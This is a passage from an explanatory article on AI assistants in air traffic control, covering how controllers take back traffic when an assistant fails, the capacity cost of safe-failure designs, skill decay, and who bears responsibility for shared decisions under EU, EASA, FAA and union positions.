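The total is nearly 5 minutes. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each are still 72 nautical miles apart that long before they would meet. The figure is less precise than it looks, and Diedrich calls it an estimate that needs validation. The manoeuvre time is an average over all kinds of instruction, with a standard deviation of 98 seconds. Turns took 69 seconds on average, and changes of altitude took 176 seconds.

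The estimate seems too short for a peak. Two seconds may be enough for a controller to choose a solution for aircraft she has been following, but not for two she hasn't. With the 20 seconds per aircraft assumed earlier, the total rises to about 327 seconds, almost half of a 12-minute crossing. The assistant would therefore need to predict some conflicts before the aircraft entered the sector.

The recommended procedure can also hand traffic back very late. The digital controller first warns the human controller, shows a countdown and proposes a solution. She can accept the solution, take both aircraft or finish something else first. If she does nothing, she gets both aircraft automatically when the short-term conflict alert sounds, 90 to 120 seconds before the conflict. By Diedrich's own figures, noticing the alarm, deciding, instructing the pilot and completing a turn take 85 seconds, which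 barely fits in that time. The same steps with a change of altitude take 192 seconds, which is too long. Aircraft gain some separation before they finish a manoeuvre, and pilots may react faster in an emergency, but such a late handback leaves little time for a controller who is already behind.

### What a safe failure costs

Designers can make failures easier to survive, but most methods use up some of the capacity the assistant was meant to add. The table continues the same example, with a limit of 56 aircraft an hour.

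| Design | Does it help after a sudden total stop? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | No | Work equal to 8 aircraft an hour, if it causes four needless handbacks |
| Handback one aircraft at a time | No | None in normal traffic |
| Conflict-free paths | Yes | Up to 29% of the flow on a single route |
| Reserve controller | Yes, in one sector | One extra person for every four sectors |
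| Cap on traffic | Yes | 6 to 14 aircraft an hour |

Early warning gives the controller time to plan, and the experts in Diedrich's workshop liked the countdown. But the earlier the assistant has to decide that it can't solve a conflict, the more often it will be wrong. If each needless handback involves two aircraft, and the controller spends 45 seconds more on each aircraft than she would have spent monitoring it, four needless handbacks in an hour take 6 minutes of her time. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a design concept from Linköping University in Sweden, the software would monitor what the human is doing and time its messages to suit. That could make a warning less disruptive, but the software can delay it only while there is time to spare.

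Returning aircraft one at a time spreads out the controller's work. With three aircraft at two-minute intervals, her load would be about 86%, 93% and 100% as she took over each one. This is barely manageable, but better than taking all three at once. The assistant has to keep controlling the remaining aircraft until she takes them, so the method suits an assistant that is approaching its limits. The assistant should still return two aircraft in conflict together.

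In a partial failure, Diedrich's revised procedure returns all the aircraft to the controller within 30 seconds. It shows how old the failed module's data are and ranks the aircraft by their potential for conflict. The controller can at least use the ranking to decide where to start, although 30 seconds is only half the time she would need to understand three aircraft.

**Conflict-free paths** build recovery time into every instruction. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre plans this for the unsupervised mode of its ARGOS system. If an aircraft loses its data link or doesn't carry out an instruction within 2 minutes, the traffic is supposed to stay safe for a set period while a controller takes over. This is the most convincing of the five designs because it protects the aircraft even if the controller needs longer than expected. But the assistant has to keep more airspace free around each aircraft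 and can't rely on later corrections.

In its fallback mode, the Zurich centre raised its minimum separation from 5 nautical miles to 7. For aircraft following one another at 450 knots and the same altitude, this cuts the maximum flow from 90 an hour to 64. A sector has many altitudes and routes, so it would usually lose a smaller share of its capacity.

**A reserve controller** takes up staff instead of airspace. One reserve for every four single-controller sectors adds 25% to the staff needed, which is hard to justify if the service bought the assistant because it was short of controllers. The reserve also has to be following the traffic to help quickly. Zurich's second controller was qualified and in the building, but he was resting. If one fault stops the assistant in all four sectors, the reserve can help only one of them.

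**A cap on traffic** is the simplest safeguard, but it gives up the most capacity. A limit of 42 aircraft an hour keeps the controller within the 70% threshold after a failure, but loses the entire gain in capacity. A limit of 50 keeps 8 of the 14 extra aircraft, but after a failure she would have to work at 83% until the neighbouring sectors reduced the flow. A service could test whether 83% is acceptable for a quarter of an hour by stopping the assistant without warning in a simulator.

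A sensible service would probably combine a cap with conflict-free paths, since both still work when the assistant fails. It could raise the cap in calm weather and lower it when storms make handbacks more likely. None of the five designs does much about silent errors, though a cap helps a little by leaving the controller more time to look for them.

### Keeping the skill to take over

All these designs assume that the controller can still do the assistant's work. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned by working manually, and that later generations won't have those skills. A controller who trains with an assistant from the start may never have handled 50 aircraft an hour alone.

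In a survey that EASA (2025) published, aviation professionals also worried that human knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over tasks partly or fully. The survey recorded opinions, so it does not show that skills have declined.

Other professions provide more direct evidence. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and working out the next step.

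A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a similar problem among experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI for colonoscopy, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but it compared only the three months before the change with the three months after.

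No comparable study of controllers is possible yet, because assistants that instruct aircraft have not been in regular use. In the example, the controller still handles two thirds of the traffic, including most of the difficult flights, so she would probably keep her ability to solve conflicts. She is more likely to lose practice at keeping track of ten aircraft at once, which she needs to do when the assistant stops. The pilots' results suggest that this kind of skill fades first.

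Regular periods of manual control, as Bainbridge suggested, would help. If the controller worked without the assistant for one hour in ten, with the limit at 42 instead of 56, the sector's average capacity would fall by only 2.5%. Managers could avoid most of that loss by choosing quiet hours, but she would then practise with less traffic than she would face after a failure at the peak.

Controllers therefore need to practise handling failures at peak traffic in a simulator. After Überlingen, the German investigators recommended initial and recurrent simulator training in emergency procedures, including how to restore separation quickly. For a controller who handles traffic for 4 hours a day on 200 days a year, four 2-hour sessions a year would take 1% of that time. Each session could include an unexpected failure at the highest traffic level the service allows with the assistant. If experienced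 controllers regularly lost separation in these runs, the service would know that its limit was too high.

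## Who is responsible for a shared decision?

If experienced controllers lose separation in a simulator, the service can lower its traffic limit and run the exercise again. After a loss of separation in live traffic, it also has to establish who was responsible, which can mean four things:

- **Authority** is the right to make a decision.
- **Ability** is having the time, information and means to make it well.
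- **Accountability** is having to answer for it to an employer or regulator.
- **Legal liability** is having to pay compensation or face punishment if a court finds fault.

A controller who works alone usually has the first three together. With an assistant, they can come apart within seconds.

### A veto that expires during a radio call

Suppose an assistant works in veto mode with a 30-second limit and announces that it will descend an aircraft to 31,000 feet. The executive has just cleared another aircraft nearby to climb to the same altitude. She hasn't entered this clearance yet, because a third pilot called about a passenger with chest pains. The call lasts 40 seconds. When she looks back at the display, the limit has passed and the assistant has sent the instruction. She turns one of the aircraft, but they still pass 4 nautical miles apart, one less than the minimum.

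| | Controller | Assistant | Air traffic service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could veto the descent | Could send it if she didn't | Chose veto mode and the 30-second limit |
| Ability to prevent the mistake | Very little during the call | Lacked the new clearance | Could have required consent for such descents |
| Accountability | To her employer and the licensing authority | None | To the regulator |
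| Legal liability | Possible in some countries | None, but its developer may be liable for a defect | Likely to face claims if anyone is hurt |

The controller bears some of the blame, since entering the clearance was her job and would have taken a few seconds. But the service could have predicted that she would miss announcements. In the simple queue model used earlier, a controller who is busy 83% of the time can't get to about 60% of announcements before their 30-second limits expire. If the assistant makes 20 announcements in the busiest hour, she can get to only about 8 in time, even though she has authority over all of them.

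### Licence duties and the AI Act

Regulation (EU) 2015/340 sets out a licensed controller's duties. She may work only in positions for which her licence is valid, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. If she doubts that she can work safely, she must stop and tell her employer at once. That duty suits illness or fatigue better than a peak that builds up in two minutes, when she can't leave until somebody replaces her. EASA lists the regulation among those affected by its work on AI rules.

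Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also places a duty on those who build high-risk AI systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

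A veto button lets the controller override the assistant in principle, but it is doubtful that she can oversee it "effectively" when most of the announcements expire before she reads them. Knowing about automation bias doesn't help her either, because she doesn't have enough time.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to an air traffic assistant. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation law, including the one on controllers' licences. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures.

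The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 108, the route into aviation rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices |

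A safety assistant in a power grid control room may therefore have to comply with Article 14 from December 2027. The date for an air traffic assistant depends on when the Commission adopts aviation rules.

Article 108 refers only to the part of the Act that deals with the system itself. The duty to give human overseers the necessary training, authority and support is in another part, so this protection could be lost unless aviation rules provide for it separately.

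Article 108 also covers only AI systems that are "safety components". According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the term excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or automation, and the developer determines the intended purpose. An assistant that separates aircraft clearly has a safety purpose. But a developer could argue that an assistant that only takes over routine handovers does not, even though a controller who relies on it at peak traffic may be unable to cope if it stops.

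### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposal for binding AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. The proposal covers assistance (EASA's Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

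In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the framework classifies AI systems by how much authority they have and sets requirements according to their effect on safety. Operators should understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely. Organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Safety-related systems could not keep learning while in use, so developers would introduce changes through documented updates.

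EASA gave more detail in its September 2026 conference paper, calling for "a clear and workable human role", with provision for training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It added that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is the right test for peak traffic, and the expired veto would probably fail it. EASA also raised the question of who remains responsible when automation is advanced, but did not answer it.

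The same paper proposes that an AI tool used within an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if the organisation relies on the output without such checks. By the same reasoning, a service shouldn't count the controller as a check on an assistant if she has time to read only two announcements in five.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would link the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation, including air traffic control. The September paper's list of recent EASA publications doesn't include it. Without that link, the framework describes a good human role but doesn't yet change the duties of controllers or their employers.

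### The American position

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a plan rather than a regulation, warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to rest with people. Unusually, the FAA both employs most of the country's controllers and regulates their work.

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, people harmed by an FAA controller's negligence generally seek compensation by suing the government rather than the controller. In December 2025 the government admitted liability for the Washington collision, partly because the controller had not followed the procedure for letting pilots keep themselves apart by sight. A controller who is not sued can still face discipline or lose certification.

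The same law largely protects the government from claims over policy choices. A court might treat the decision to introduce veto mode, or to set the limit at 30 seconds, as one of these. Lawyers for an injured passenger would then have a reason to focus on the controller's late entry, even if the system's design contributed more.

### Taking the blame for the system

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

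In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. She had more opportunity to prevent the accident than the executive in the veto example, and a person supervising an automated system can still be at fault.

A Japanese aviation case shows how unpredictable legal liability can be. In 2001 a trainee controller confused two airliners and told the wrong one to descend. Its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a climb instruction, but the captain followed the controller. The airliners narrowly missed each other, and the sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people. In 2010 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the trainee and the supervising controller.

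The Überlingen collision of 2002 involved a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS, but a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic service, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. We can't know how the court would have treated the controller on duty, because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in February 2004. Investigators published their findings on the controller's working conditions three months later.

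These cases support part of Elish's argument. The controller's last instruction is easy to see, but it takes an investigation to uncover the staffing decision or software design behind it. The Swiss convictions show, however, that courts can look beyond the last person to act.

### Keeping one person in charge

The reply to Elish is that somebody has to be in charge. If responsibility is spread among the controller, the service and the developer, each may assume another is dealing with the problem. A single accountable person knows she has to act and doesn't need to negotiate first.

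At peak traffic, this argument is strong for decisions still to be made. When two aircraft are converging, a controller can't spend half a minute working out who controls one of them, and contradictory instructions can be fatal, as they were at Überlingen.

The person or system in charge during an emergency need not take all the blame afterwards. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, so authority is clear although a machine issues the command. The controller therefore doesn't have to answer for a manoeuvre she couldn't direct.

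The argument for a single accountable person is much weaker for an expired veto. Making the controller accountable for all 20 announcements doesn't give her time to read the other 12, and it may lead her to check announcements when she should be watching the traffic. If the service wants her to be accountable for each one, it has to use consent mode, reduce the traffic or give her fewer announcements.

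A better rule would be to treat anything the assistant does after the veto period expires as the service's decision. The controller would still have to act once she noticed a problem, and she would answer for her own mistakes, such as the missing entry. But the service would answer for allowing the assistant to act when she hadn't responded. European rules already require each air traffic service to have an accountable manager, so a named person with the power to change the design would still be responsible.

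### What controllers and pilots want

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has a policy that AI should only support controllers' decisions, never replace them. Its *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) also sets out a policy that responsibility should be proportionate to the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene.

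Ability is a better measure than the level of automation. An assistant in veto mode has the same level of automation all day, but the controller misses far more of its announcements at peak traffic. A discount based on the level alone would treat quiet and busy hours the same. Proportional responsibility also works only after the event, because a controller needs her full authority to separate two aircraft.

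Under IFATCA's policy, a controller isn't responsible if an automated system's solution leads to a loss of separation. But if she ignores advice she believes is wrong and separation is lost, IFATCA expects that she will "most certainly" bear the liability in practice. Following the assistant would then be safer for her career even when she doubts its advice, which adds a legal reason for automation bias to the psychological ones. IFATCA argues that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled.

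A year later, IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) went further. It argues that controllers can't reasonably be fully accountable for errors from opaque automation whose design they can't influence. It recommends that designers, manufacturers, regulators, air traffic services and operators share responsibility according to their actual control and knowledge. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, Baumgartner, who coordinates the federation's work with SESAR, calls liability perhaps "the biggest elephant in the room" and credits EASA's proposal with a first approach to the question.

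Pilots' organisations put more emphasis on human authority. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority", with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. It opposes rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

The association also published a joint paper with the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. De Vos (2026) reports in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* that the paper argues people who are accountable for the outcome need matching authority and control over the system, and need to understand it. The paper also argues that AI should present options rather than directives, and that pilots should always be able to override it.

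This would rule out veto mode for anything important, because in that mode the assistant acts without a human decision. The position is consistent, but it sacrifices most of the time an assistant could save at peak traffic. It is also hard to reconcile with TCAS, which isn't AI but issues directives because a crew about to collide has no time to compare options.

### What services and developers say

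Air traffic services and developers tend to state who makes the final decision but not who is liable if something goes wrong. The FAA stresses that human managers review SMART's recommendations, and CODA's developers leave the task of keeping aircraft separated to the controller.

CODA's approach matches authority to ability better than the Maastricht simulation, in which controllers were responsible for delegated flights they were hardly watching. Developers have an interest in leaving the final decision to a person, because a court may then examine that person's conduct before the software.

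The regulatory team at CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, told Halldale that EASA's proposal is meant to ensure that AI systems meet safety expectations "by design". If safety depends on design, it is hard to argue that the operator, rather than the developer, should be liable when a design fails.

IFATCA discusses the possibility that liability will shift from operators to technology providers, with courts asking whether the technology was defective instead of whether a person was negligent. New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured passenger could claim against the maker of a defective assistant without proving negligence, but would still have to show a defect. The developer could reply that the assistant did exactly what the air traffic service had configured it to do.

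### Honest errors

Aviation depends on people reporting their own mistakes, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment. The principle of "just culture" therefore protects front-line staff from punishment for actions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. EU law has included this definition since 2014, although national criminal law can still apply. The US FAA has run a voluntary reporting programme for controllers since 2008.

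Shared decisions make it harder to tell an honest error from a violation. A controller who misses the chance to veto a proposal during an urgent radio call has clearly made at most an honest error. Approving 50 proposals in an hour without checking them is deliberate and could look like a violation, but at peak traffic the controller wouldn't have had time to check them all.

Safety investigators often ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same situation. If most would, punishing one controller won't prevent the next error. If a service requires controllers to verify every proposal but sets traffic levels that make this impossible, it turns normal behaviour into a violation and creates the crumple zone that Elish described.

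IFATCA wants terms such as "honest error" and "gross negligence" redefined for work with AI. A useful definition would account for how much time the controller had and what the display showed her. It should also protect a controller who rejects correct advice in good faith. Otherwise, she will have a reason to accept advice she doubts.

Protecting controllers who report mistakes matters for safety as well as fairness. When a controller corrects an assistant's mistake in time, it may not set off an alarm or bring aircraft too close together, so the service might learn about it only if she reports it. If she fears questions about the proposals she didn't check, she may not report it, and the same mistake may reach a colleague who doesn't catch it.

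### What records to keep

Radio and radar recordings can show investigators how busy a controller was, as they did after the Washington collision. When an AI assistant is involved, investigators also need to know what information the software used and what the controller had a chance to see. In an air traffic control example of their oversight framework, Gaube and colleagues suggest tamper-proof logs and tools for replaying possible rule breaches.

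For the expired veto, a useful record would contain:

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Software version, mode and time limit | Which rules the service had approved |
| Altitudes and clearances the assistant was using | That it lacked the new clearance |
| When and where the announcement appeared | Whether the controller could have seen it |
| Radio calls, other alerts and number of aircraft | That she was on the radio for the full 30 seconds |
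| How the announcement ended | That the limit expired and she didn't approve it |
| When the instruction went out, and the pilot's reply | Who or what issued it, and how long she had to correct it |

The log should never record an expired veto as "accepted". If it does, a review might find that the controller accepted all 20 announcements in an hour when she saw only 8. Recording the two separately would also let the service see from the share of expired announcements, well before an accident, that its controllers have lost the ability to intervene. A service could set a limit, such as 10%, above which it must reduce traffic or switch to consent mode.

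More detailed records can also do harm. According to IFATCA's summary, EASA's 2024 guidance includes the aim that an AI teammate should detect its user's poor decisions in time-critical situations. A log of these assessments could help developers find where controllers' decisions differ from the software's. But in a disciplinary hearing, the software's assessments could also be used as evidence against the controller who had to correct it.

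The pilots' organisations want operational data kept for safety purposes and protected from punitive or commercial use. They are especially cautious about eye tracking and physiological sensors, according to de Vos. The service doesn't need eye-tracking or physiological data for most questions about a shared decision. The radio recording already shows that the controller was talking, and the time stamps show that she had no chance to read the announcement.
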